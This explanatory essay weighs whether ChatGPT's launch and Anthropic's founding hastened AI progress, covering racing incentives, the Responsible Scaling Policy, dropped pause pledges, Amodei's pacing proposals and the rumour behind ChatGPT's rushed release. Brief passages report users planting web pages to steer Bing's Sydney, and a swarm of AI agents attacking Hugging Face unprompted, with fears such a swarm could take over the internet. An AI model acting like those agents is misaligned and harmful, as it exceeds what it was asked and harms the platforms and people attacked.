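In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a test. It behaved erratically and could turn hostile towards its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed what a company could get from the next best method after a few months' work, and that the result was "economically unviable". He pointed out that users of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation, had been trying to misuse ChatGPT for weeks with much less disastrous results.

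The case is weaker evidence because Bing differed from ChatGPT in more than its lack of RLHF. Sydney could search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find so that they could steer its answers. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time. One reply also argued that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

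Sydney is weak evidence, because we can only guess how it was trained and Microsoft is only one company. The episode still counts against Habryka's assumption that a company without RLHF would have had nothing to launch, since Microsoft launched its chatbot despite its flaws. But it did so after ChatGPT had shown how much there was to gain, and it might have waited longer if nobody had seen that yet.

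### Profit, nations and who is in charge

Christiano thought that he and Habryka disagreed about more than RLHF. He tended to believe that fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka tended to see the process as "contingent and random". Christiano listed events that had each influenced AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the training of PaLM. He argued that if each had the enormous effect people claimed for it, their combined effect would far exceed the variation there was to explain.

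The objection does not make Habryka's figure of $10 billion for ChatGPT impossible on its face. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, rather than the effects themselves. A commenter gave the example of investment that typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

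When causes depend on each other, their individual effects can add up to more than the total effect. Another commenter imagined two founders, neither of whom would have started a successful company without the other. Each can count the whole company as an effect of their own decision, so adding their effects together counts it twice. After Christiano and Habryka agreed on what counted as AI investment, their estimates of how much ChatGPT had shortened timelines differed by only weeks.

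If fundamentals matter most, a race seems bound to occur whoever leads the firms. Suppose two companies can both build a more capable model. If one builds it, the other will want to build it too, to avoid losing customers, staff and investors. If one holds back, the other will still want to build it, because it would have the market to itself. So both build it, even if both would prefer that neither did.

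This reasoning applies no matter who runs the companies. A cautious chief executive faces the same incentives as a reckless one, and if he holds back anyway, investors and engineers can go to a company that doesn't. The reasoning is similar for governments, which seek military and economic advantage instead of profit.

OpenAI's history is some evidence for this view. In its Charter, OpenAI expresses concern that the last stage of AI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. But in March 2023 it left the model's size, hardware and training methods out of the GPT-4 technical report, citing competition as well as safety.

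National rivalry also came before the chatbots. Chinese national, provincial and city governments helped set up Zhejiang Lab in 2017 and Peng Cheng Lab and BAAI in 2018, before GPT-3. Ding and Xiao write that BAAI appears to be China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI. They also found a good deal of nationalist talk about large models in Chinese media. Some Chinese observers were anxious because OpenAI did not offer its models in China, and companies boasted of training on Chinese hardware.

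Incentives of this kind make a race likely, but they don't explain its timing. They were much the same in 2021 as in 2023, yet the labs behaved quite differently. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine months and OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Defenders of the structural argument can answer that nobody knew how large the rewards were until ChatGPT revealed them. That may well be true, but if so, most of what people who blame the launch claim is also true.

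A better defense of this view is that many labs could have launched a chatbot. Suppose each of five labs independently has a 5% chance of releasing a public chatbot in any given month. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the average wait for the first release is a little over four months. With only one lab, the average wait is twenty months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why any single launch matters less when many labs could launch.

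The calculation fails if the labs do not act independently. If all five are waiting for somebody else to prove that the public wants a chatbot, each one's monthly chance of launching may be close to zero until the first launch, and then jump. In that case, a large number of capable labs does not guarantee an early start.

Incentives don't determine the speed of the race either. Between late 2020 and March 2022, Alphabet's labs trained Gopher, LaMDA and Chinchilla with almost the same amount of compute. A month later Google published PaLM, which had used more than four times as much. Pressure from rivals had hardly changed in that month, so Google's own decisions and the chips it had available must explain much of the jump.

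The number of competitors is just as uncertain. Rethink Priorities estimates that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million, but that with about $10 million, an organisation would have needed only around four people with two years' experience of training large models. Many more companies could have afforded that than tried it. Cheaper computing increased the number of possible competitors, but each new lab still needed particular people to start it, and some of those people at OpenAI could choose between staying and founding a rival.

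## The dispute over Anthropic's founding

Anthropic's founders led much of OpenAI's work on scaling before they left to compete with it. Critics within the AI safety community, which gave the company money, staff and goodwill in its early years, think the founders sped up AI development first by building GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then by setting up another well-funded lab. Anthropic argues that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that people who worry about it can do more good at the frontier than outside it.

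The critics who make the longest case against Anthropic admit that they leave out many nuances and some of the good its staff have done. They think the company already argues its own side well and that someone should argue the other.

### What the founders did at OpenAI

Hao's book describes how Dario Amodei's safety work led him to scaling. In 2017 one of his teams was testing RLHF on toy problems, such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. He wanted to use it on a language model good enough to discuss human values, but GPT-1 was too weak. He began working with Alec Radford, who had developed GPT-1, and their researchers trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

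Amodei came to think scaling was perhaps the fastest route to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make the model safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand Nvidia chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, researchers called a model large if it had needed a few dozen chips. Some colleagues doubted that this would work, and others wanted to scale up more gradually. Altman and other leaders sided with Amodei, who soon became vice president for research.

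Amodei's future co-founders did much of the other work on scaling laws and GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, a friend of his from graduate school, led the research on scaling laws. Four of Anthropic's seven founders (Amodei, Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish) co-wrote the January 2020 paper on them, and Brown and another founder, Benjamin Mann, were the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy, Anthropic itself credits members of its founding team with developing the scaling laws and leading the effort to train GPT-3.

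Critics ask why anyone who wanted time for safety research would publish the method. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind, a rival lab, to put more resources into language models, after Irving had circulated a memo there arguing for scaling.

The critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI's papers hastened the scaling laws or a model like GPT-3 by only about six months. These figures could both be roughly right, because a public chatbot also needed an executive willing to fund and launch it. But the critics assume that the leaders of Google and Meta would have stayed as reluctant to do this for years as they were just after GPT-3, and nobody can check that.

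People around Amodei also defended fast scaling as a way to reduce the hardware overhang. Looking back, Christiano still thought this benefit was real. He guessed that it was worth more than all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower.

The critics reply that the stock of chips isn't fixed. OpenAI's demand for computing power led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, so fast scaling used up the overhang but also helped to replace it. This seems a fair objection, though it doesn't show which effect was bigger.

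All of this happened before Anthropic existed. The founders' years at OpenAI show how much they could speed up a lab that employed them, but not how their new company affected the race. GPT-3 and the scaling laws would still have been public if the founders had left AI in December 2020.

### A new lab in a hurry

According to Hao, Amodei and others complained about Altman to individual board members before they left. They thought he had settled the Microsoft deal and the commercial release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. Amodei had planned to scale first and release later, but he did not control the releases.

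The scaling laws the group had discovered gave them a reason to leave quickly. These implied that the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, so anyone who waited might never be able to afford to compete. "We're on a clock, you know?" one of those who left told Hao. Hao accepts that they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but she thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. She thinks Anthropic then differed from OpenAI more in style than in substance, since it also pursued scale and kept secrets.

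Critics see a pattern in which distrust of one lab leads to the founding of another. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI under Altman. Both sets of founders talked about safety and drew early support from people who cared about it, and both labs came to depend on a technology giant for money and chips. Amazon alone invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

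The critics' best evidence that Anthropic meant to race is an investor pitch that leaked to the news site TechCrunch in April 2023. In it, Anthropic planned a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. The company expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months and to need about 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model. TechCrunch exaggerated in describing this as several orders of magnitude more compute than the biggest existing models had used, since Google's PaLM had used a quarter as much. Anthropic also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

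By July 2023 Anthropic's Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at a time, about 75,000 words, when ChatGPT's limit was 32,768 tokens. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, became a favourite of programmers working on large codebases. In October 2024 Anthropic was the first to offer "computer use", in which the model operates a computer by itself, though the early version worked badly, and it later released Claude Code.

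Critics concede that none of Anthropic's products up to 2024 went far beyond the state of the art, and that the company has released models less recklessly than OpenAI. They object more to the direction of its work. Ten years earlier, a list of projects for safety researchers to warn against would probably have included AI agents that write code on their own and act on the internet.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much pressure these products put on rivals. Altman declared a "code red" at about the same time as Claude Code's late-2025 update, but OpenAI was also losing ground to Google.

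### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's case starts from the same scaling laws. If more computing power predictably produces better models, and the largest training runs still cost far less than a space telescope, then rapid progress will probably continue whether or not any one company takes part. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition to advanced AI that lasted centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected.

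Anthropic then argues that safety research needs the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how every method performs as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need strong evidence of the danger, which Anthropic thinks can come only from large models. A university or small institute could not afford to train them, so the company concluded that a lab that cared about safety had to be at the frontier.

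Anthropic admitted that this involved a "difficult trade-off", because safety research on large models might itself hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. It offered some reassurance by saying that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That statement is narrower than people sometimes remember, since it explains why Anthropic kept certain results to itself but doesn't promise that the company would refrain from building better models.

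By Anthropic's own account, how much good it could do depended on how hard AI safety turns out to be. If the problem is easy, Anthropic makes little difference. If it is hard but solvable, the company can find safe training methods and spread them. If it is nearly impossible to solve, the company's job is to prove this and raise the alarm so that institutions stop the dangerous work. This last case matters to the dispute because it commits Anthropic to calling for a halt under some conditions, and a company with investors may find those conditions hard to recognise.

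In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the independent researcher Matuschak wrote that he found nothing in it about incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He also wanted to know how the company would affect other labs and why they would pay attention to its safety work.

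Amodei has since answered the question about other labs with what he calls the race to the top, meaning competition that pushes rivals to adopt better safety practices. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so companies that lose recruits have a reason to copy those practices. Detailed public reports on risk help society supervise the whole industry. If all this works, the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

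This dispute reflects a disagreement about safety research. The critics who guess that the founders brought AGI years closer also think nobody will find a way to control it, so they value every year of delay and think Anthropic's research does almost nothing to make up for lost time. Anthropic's defenders mostly doubt that theory can solve the problem without real systems to work on, and they think an earlier start gives more time to study systems that are still weak. Two people could therefore agree that Anthropic brought some capability forward by six months and still disagree about whether that was bad.

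### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Many supporters believed in 2022 and 2023 that Anthropic had a policy of training frontier models for safety research while selling only second-best models and letting other labs move first. Its behaviour seemed to fit. The company had held back its first Claude until, by its own account, the gap between that model and the public state of the art had narrowed, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

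Amodei encouraged this impression. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration around the start of that year, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He thought Anthropic should not build far bigger models than other labs, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, believed that the company had committed in conversation not to push the frontier meaningfully. A writer who discussed scaling with Amodei in October 2022 came away with a similar impression.

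Others understood Anthropic's position more loosely. One employee, who had studied the company's strategy before joining, thought it would consider carefully when to release models, but never thought it had ruled out advancing the state of the art. Investors who took the pitch about getting too far ahead at face value would have understood it differently again.

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and claimed that it outperformed its peers. Critics replied that the company was misleading people whether or not the claim was true, because either it had pushed the frontier or its advertising was wrong.

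Claude 3 did much better than GPT-4 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. On most other tests it was only slightly better than the original GPT-4, and it did worse than the version OpenAI had released the previous November. GPT-4 was a year old by then, and OpenAI was presumably well into developing its successor. Claude 3 had caught up with the public frontier and advanced it slightly, on GPQA.

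Defenders tried to reconcile the different impressions by arguing that a lab can be far ahead in private without selling its best model. They also argued that two leading labs with unreleased improvements could discourage newcomers by responding to each one with lower prices or a better model. On this view, investors could hope that Anthropic would keep a lead over newcomers while OpenAI stayed in front. Critics found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions in a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Defenders reasonably replied that OpenAI had raised tens of billions after telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

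Still, "anyone" in the pitch to investors most naturally includes OpenAI. Most likely, Amodei at first intended to avoid pushing the frontier, the plan changed around ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic did little to correct supporters who thought it still held. Anthropic never publicly committed to the plan, so releasing Claude 3 broke no public promise. But the company gained recruits and goodwill from supporters' belief in the plan, so the critics have a reasonable complaint about its candour.

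Whether Anthropic broke an implied promise is a separate question from whether Claude 3 sped anything up. If OpenAI had responded to Claude 3 by releasing its next model three months earlier, it would have had to take those months from pretraining, RLHF, safety testing or product work. It could hardly have shortened the training, since the new model needed to beat Claude 3. Safety testing and product work would have been the easiest to cut, so OpenAI would have taken less care before release.

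There is no good evidence that OpenAI sped up its schedule in response to Claude 3. At the time, people who defended the launch expected no change in OpenAI's schedule, because Claude 3 was barely ahead of its competitors and Google had already announced a similar model, Gemini Ultra. They also thought Anthropic's presence near the frontier had pushed OpenAI to spend more on safety.

### Whether rivals copied the good parts

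The best example of a race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the danger they posed and made further scaling conditional on protective measures at each level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies, as Amodei's theory predicts.

Rival companies had other reasons to publish such policies. The leading companies were asked to outline them before Britain's AI safety summit that November, and Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to the British and American governments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then called ARC Evals, had also been developing the approach and may have influenced OpenAI directly. Anthropic published first, which probably helped, but its rivals would perhaps have published something similar within a year or so anyway.

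Nor did everyone think the thing was worth copying. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, found that the policies lacked core parts of ordinary risk management and painted too rosy a picture. He would have started from existing standards. Christiano was more hopeful. He thought good policies could greatly reduce risk and make regulation likelier, though he didn't regard voluntary commitments as a substitute for it. (He had joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board a month earlier.)

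Amodei also describes a more everyday mechanism. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. The only firsthand account of this mechanism comes from Amodei, who benefits from it as Anthropic's chief executive and doesn't name the practices.

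In a later case that is easier to check, a rival matched Anthropic quickly and in public. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who can verify whether a company follows its own safety rules. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, thezvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

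Anthropic's founders also hoped to shape policy, and they succeeded in California. In 2024 the state legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The model in the leaked pitch was too small to be covered. Anthropic declined to support the original bill. It argued that nobody yet knew what the best practices were, so the state should punish companies after a disaster instead of enforcing standards beforehand, and should not create a new agency to supervise them.

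After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom with cautious support. The bill's supporters valued the letter, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic evidently had influence as a frontier company, and it used that influence first to weaken the strongest bill proposed and then to help it a little. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, while arguing that such laws should focus on transparency and not overburden companies.

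Amodei concedes that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says the strategy works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead. thezvi responds that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safer practice, and drawing others into both. If a lab in second place can still improve its rivals' behaviour, the case for Anthropic being first has to rest on the extra influence it gains by leading, which nobody has measured.

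### The pledge to pause

In 2023 the Responsible Scaling Policy gave Anthropic's supporters a reason to believe the company would stop if it had to. Anthropic had already said it planned to develop models beyond a certain threshold only if it could meet safety standards. Christiano argued that such policies made a pause more likely if protective measures weren't ready in time.

The company loosened these commitments in stages. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without having published a definition of the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked.

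In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer reported the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*.

For the critics this settles the matter, because the company kept its promise to stop only until stopping might put it at a disadvantage. The change does support their prediction, and Matuschak's, that incentives would weaken good intentions. It also creates a perverse incentive if only a lab with a lead is in a position to pause, because a lab that wants to be able to pause then has a reason to get ahead, and by Amodei's own account getting ahead accelerates the field.

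Anthropic's defenders can argue that a lab without a lead gains little by pausing alone, because its rivals would keep advancing the frontier almost as fast and the lab would lose influence over their behavior. The 2023 pledge would therefore have done the least good in a close race, which is also when a company would be most tempted to break it. But this argument applied just as well when Anthropic made the pledge, and Anthropic won support for the pledge by presenting it as a real constraint.

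Anthropic has since acted better than the new text might suggest. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The pretraining delay he announced in November helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

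The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that the delay happened, since the company mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that products kept shipping on schedule. A voluntary delay is evidence of what Anthropic wants to do, but it doesn't assure rivals that the company will delay again, so it gives them no reason to slow down.

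### Pacing the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI development, which would bind only if the other leading labs took part. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe this was a genuine call to slow down. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

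In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

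Amodei's plan combined the embedded evaluators with agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt to coordinate with other governments. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because legislation is slow. He had already complained about this slowness in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

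Amodei rejects the idea that his call was an admission that Anthropic's critics were right. They had claimed for years that speed was the danger. He thinks a pause made "little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. They couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the latest models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

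Amodei could consistently believe that speed did little harm in 2023 and a great deal in 2026 if Anthropic's founding merely shifted the whole timeline earlier by a fixed amount. The period between the first models worth studying and the first truly dangerous ones would then start earlier but last just as long, and a slowdown in 2026 would still lengthen it.

Amodei's position is weaker if Anthropic sped up progress or increased the number of competitors. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period, and more competitors would mean more labs that have to agree before anyone can slow down. Agreement has proved difficult. Altman, Musk and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, but Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Many things besides Anthropic produced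 that situation, so an admission that the industry now moves too fast doesn't show how much of the speed came from Anthropic.

In November Amodei added figures to his proposal, recommending that the law require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait immediately, as an experiment, and might lengthen it. Research on alignment and security would be exempt.

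The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was close to speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After seeing the numbers, he thought 85 km/h would have been fairer than 50.

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waits of 14 days each would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months, close to the year or two that Amodei says could make a large difference. These totals are upper limits on the time gained, because researchers would keep using older models to improve the next one while they waited. So by Amodei's standard,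 his proposed law might be enough if every lab obeyed it, but the step Anthropic has taken is far too small.

Amodei published his first essay about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading and the second eleven days after. Some people took the first for marketing ahead of the share sale, as Alberto notes. The company had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches. The timing is weak evidence of motive, since a company can profit from statements it sincerely believes.

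### Two different worlds without Anthropic

Amodei claims that the risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the founders would have done instead, such as staying at OpenAI or leaving AI development altogether.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, the industry would have had one fewer frontier lab. That might have eased the pressure on the others, although formal models of racing differ on how much one more lab matters. But OpenAI would have kept the people who led GPT-3 and the seven colleagues who soon followed them out. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and with this team it might have taken less time. The next capability might well have arrived earlier, at a company the founders had come to distrust.

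The effect on how carefully AI is developed is just as uncertain. Amodei and his allies lost the argover over GPT-3's release in 2020, and the cautious faction that remained at OpenAI also lost the board's fight with Altman in November 2023. If the fourteen people who left for Anthropic, including a vice president, had stayed, they could have changed the outcome of that fight or prevented it. They could also have lost it and founded Anthropic three years later, with far more catching up to do.

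Many critics would have preferred Anthropic's founders to give up building AI, especially if they had also campaigned against scaling, as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru did. She lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. If the founders had quit, the field would have lost some of its most experienced people, and it is hard to see how capabilities could have arrived earlier than they did, unless the founders' absence made the remaining labs less careful. The delay might still have been short. Google, DeepMind and Meta could all train models of GPT-3's size by mid-2022, and investors who wanted a share in AI would have found other start-ups, some of which would presumably have cared less about safety.

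If Anthropic had never been founded, there would also be no Anthropic safety research, and perhaps no Responsible Scaling Policy until METR or a government persuaded another lab to write one. How much that loss would matter depends on whether such research works, which people have long disputed.

Anthropic's claim looks strongest if, without Anthropic, its founders would have quit and a careless start-up would have taken its investors' money. The critics' claim looks strongest if nobody would have replaced the founders and their departure would have made scaling less respectable. Neither side says much about what would have happened if the founders had stayed in their jobs at OpenAI.

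Anthropic sold no product until 2023 and had little direct effect on the market before Claude 3. If its founding sped anything up before then, it most likely did so by influencing OpenAI, whose leaders reportedly knew that their former colleagues had an unreleased chatbot.

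## Whether Anthropic's unreleased chatbot brought ChatGPT forward

In 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot and chose not to release it. Its chief executive says this was partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then hurried ChatGPT out, reportedly because it had heard about Anthropic's chatbot.

### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic described a team of around 40 people when it announced a $580 million funding round in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). That summer, with about 50 people, it finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, Perrigo writes. Employees debated on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that a successful Claude would make other labs rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them, according to Rajiv Singh's 2026 feature in Open Magazine. Amodei shared enough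 of that fear to hold Claude back.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By then a few partners, including the workspace company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo, had been testing it for months.

Sources disagree about how long Anthropic had a finished chatbot before ChatGPT's launch. Perrigo puts the launch some three months after Amodei's decision, so Amodei would have decided around the end of August. Anthropic's own essay *Core views on AI safety* dates Claude's training to spring 2022, and Reuters dates it to early 2022. They may be describing different stages, since RLHF comes after the main training run. Depending on the date, Anthropic held Claude back for either about three months or more than six months before ChatGPT appeared.

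Everything known about why Anthropic held Claude back comes from Anthropic. In the 2023 essay, the company said it had preferred to use Claude for safety research and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had worried Claude "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. These explanations are compatible, but Anthropic emphasized the race more after it had happened. A company of 50 people might also have had more ordinary reasons to wait, such as the cost of running a free chatbot for the public.

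Anthropic's losses from holding back its chatbot are weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem, because nobody could have known their size in the summer of 2022. Amodei thinks the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", and Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost it billions of dollars. But even in November, OpenAI's own staff expected ChatGPT to get at most 100,000 users in its first week. The decision also earned Anthropic a good deal of trust among people who worry about AI safety, many of whom took it as proof that the company put safety above money.

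Amodei still defends the decision, though he admitted to Perrigo that it was "not totally clear-cut". Singh reports that before the 2026 share sale, the founders told investors they were prepared to repeat one decision, apparently the one to hold Claude back. They would have the votes to do so, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes between them on ordinary shareholder matters. It also requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose, defined as developing advanced AI responsibly.

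### Two weeks in November

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (June 2026), which The Indian Express carried in full, reported that Claude hastened ChatGPT's launch. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had two relevant projects underway in 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's best models, and officials at one point considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface.

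Rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November, and Altman told staff to put a chatbot together quickly. One of the four remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

Much of this had been reported before. Two months after the launch, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that OpenAI had surprised employees in mid-November 2022 by telling them to release a chatbot within two weeks. His sources said some executives feared that rivals might upstage them with a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and also hoped that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel named Anthropic as the feared rival in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, citing three people who had been at OpenAI. Hao repeated the story in her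 book and added that Anthropic had not been planning an imminent release.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), several of ChatGPT's builders, including Schulman, described the launch as a research preview of technology OpenAI had had for some time, meant to gather feedback and reveal its flaws. This could explain why OpenAI wanted to release a chatbot, but not why employees suddenly had two weeks to do it.

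A stronger version of the story circulated online in 2023. One participant in a discussion of Anthropic's strategy thought that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. He gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration. If the Reuters account is right, this overstates the rumour's effect. OpenAI already had the assistant project, Schulman's interface and a suitable model. The rumour affected when OpenAI used them, but OpenAI would have learned little from it about how to build a chatbot.

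### How far to trust the report

All the sources for the rumour's role are anonymous, and the four people who spoke to Reuters may include some who had spoken to Roose or Hao, so the accounts can't be counted as independent. But they agree on the main points, the order in mid-November and the two-week deadline. Roose learned of both within about two months, when memories were fresh and few people could have foreseen how important the rivalry with Anthropic would become.

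By June 2026 people on both sides had more reason to shape the story. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first, and OpenAI executives were telling staff that Anthropic's revenue figures were inflated. The story flatters Anthropic as the company that held back and makes OpenAI look reactive. Yet the person who said "we got to ship this in two weeks" sounded like someone who had worked at OpenAI. People rarely invent a story that makes their own side look worse, although a former employee with a grievance might.

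The claim about Altman's motive is the weakest part. Employees can testify that he gave an order and that rumours were going around, but only he knows how much the rumours mattered. He might already have been inclined to test a chatbot before GPT-4 and found that a rival was a persuasive reason to hurry. Reuters states outright that the rumours galvanised him, but is more careful about the consequences, writing that without the rivalry the boom "might not have arrived so quickly".

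If Claude existed by the summer and its existence was enough to alarm OpenAI, it is unclear why OpenAI waited until November. OpenAI may not have heard about Claude, but that would be a little surprising, because fourteen people had left OpenAI for Anthropic and, if they all stayed, they made up more than a quarter of Anthropic's staff in 2022. The best fit seems to be Hao's version, in which the rumour that mattered was that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot. The tests with partners might have started such a rumour, but nobody has established when they began or who talked.

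Fear of Anthropic quite likely influenced when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4.

### How much later ChatGPT would have come

OpenAI spent those two weeks preparing a release from parts it already had, including the underlying model. The rumour's direct effect was therefore on the release date.

If OpenAI had launched its assistant alongside GPT-4, the public would have waited about three and a half more months. This is the most natural estimate of the rumour's effect, but the wait might have been longer or shorter. OpenAI officials had only "considered" the March launch, and plans of that kind slip. Roose's sources also described a fear of rivals in general, and the stronger that fear was, the more likely it is that another rumour, about Google for instance, would have led executives to give the same order in December or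 January.

Hurrying may also have made OpenAI less careful. Hao and Warzel reported that a few employees were uncomfortable about rushing out the chatbot when preparations for GPT-4 had already stretched the company. An assistant released in March would have had several more months of testing. But it would have introduced the public to chatbots with a much stronger model, before OpenAI had seen how millions of people use and abuse one.

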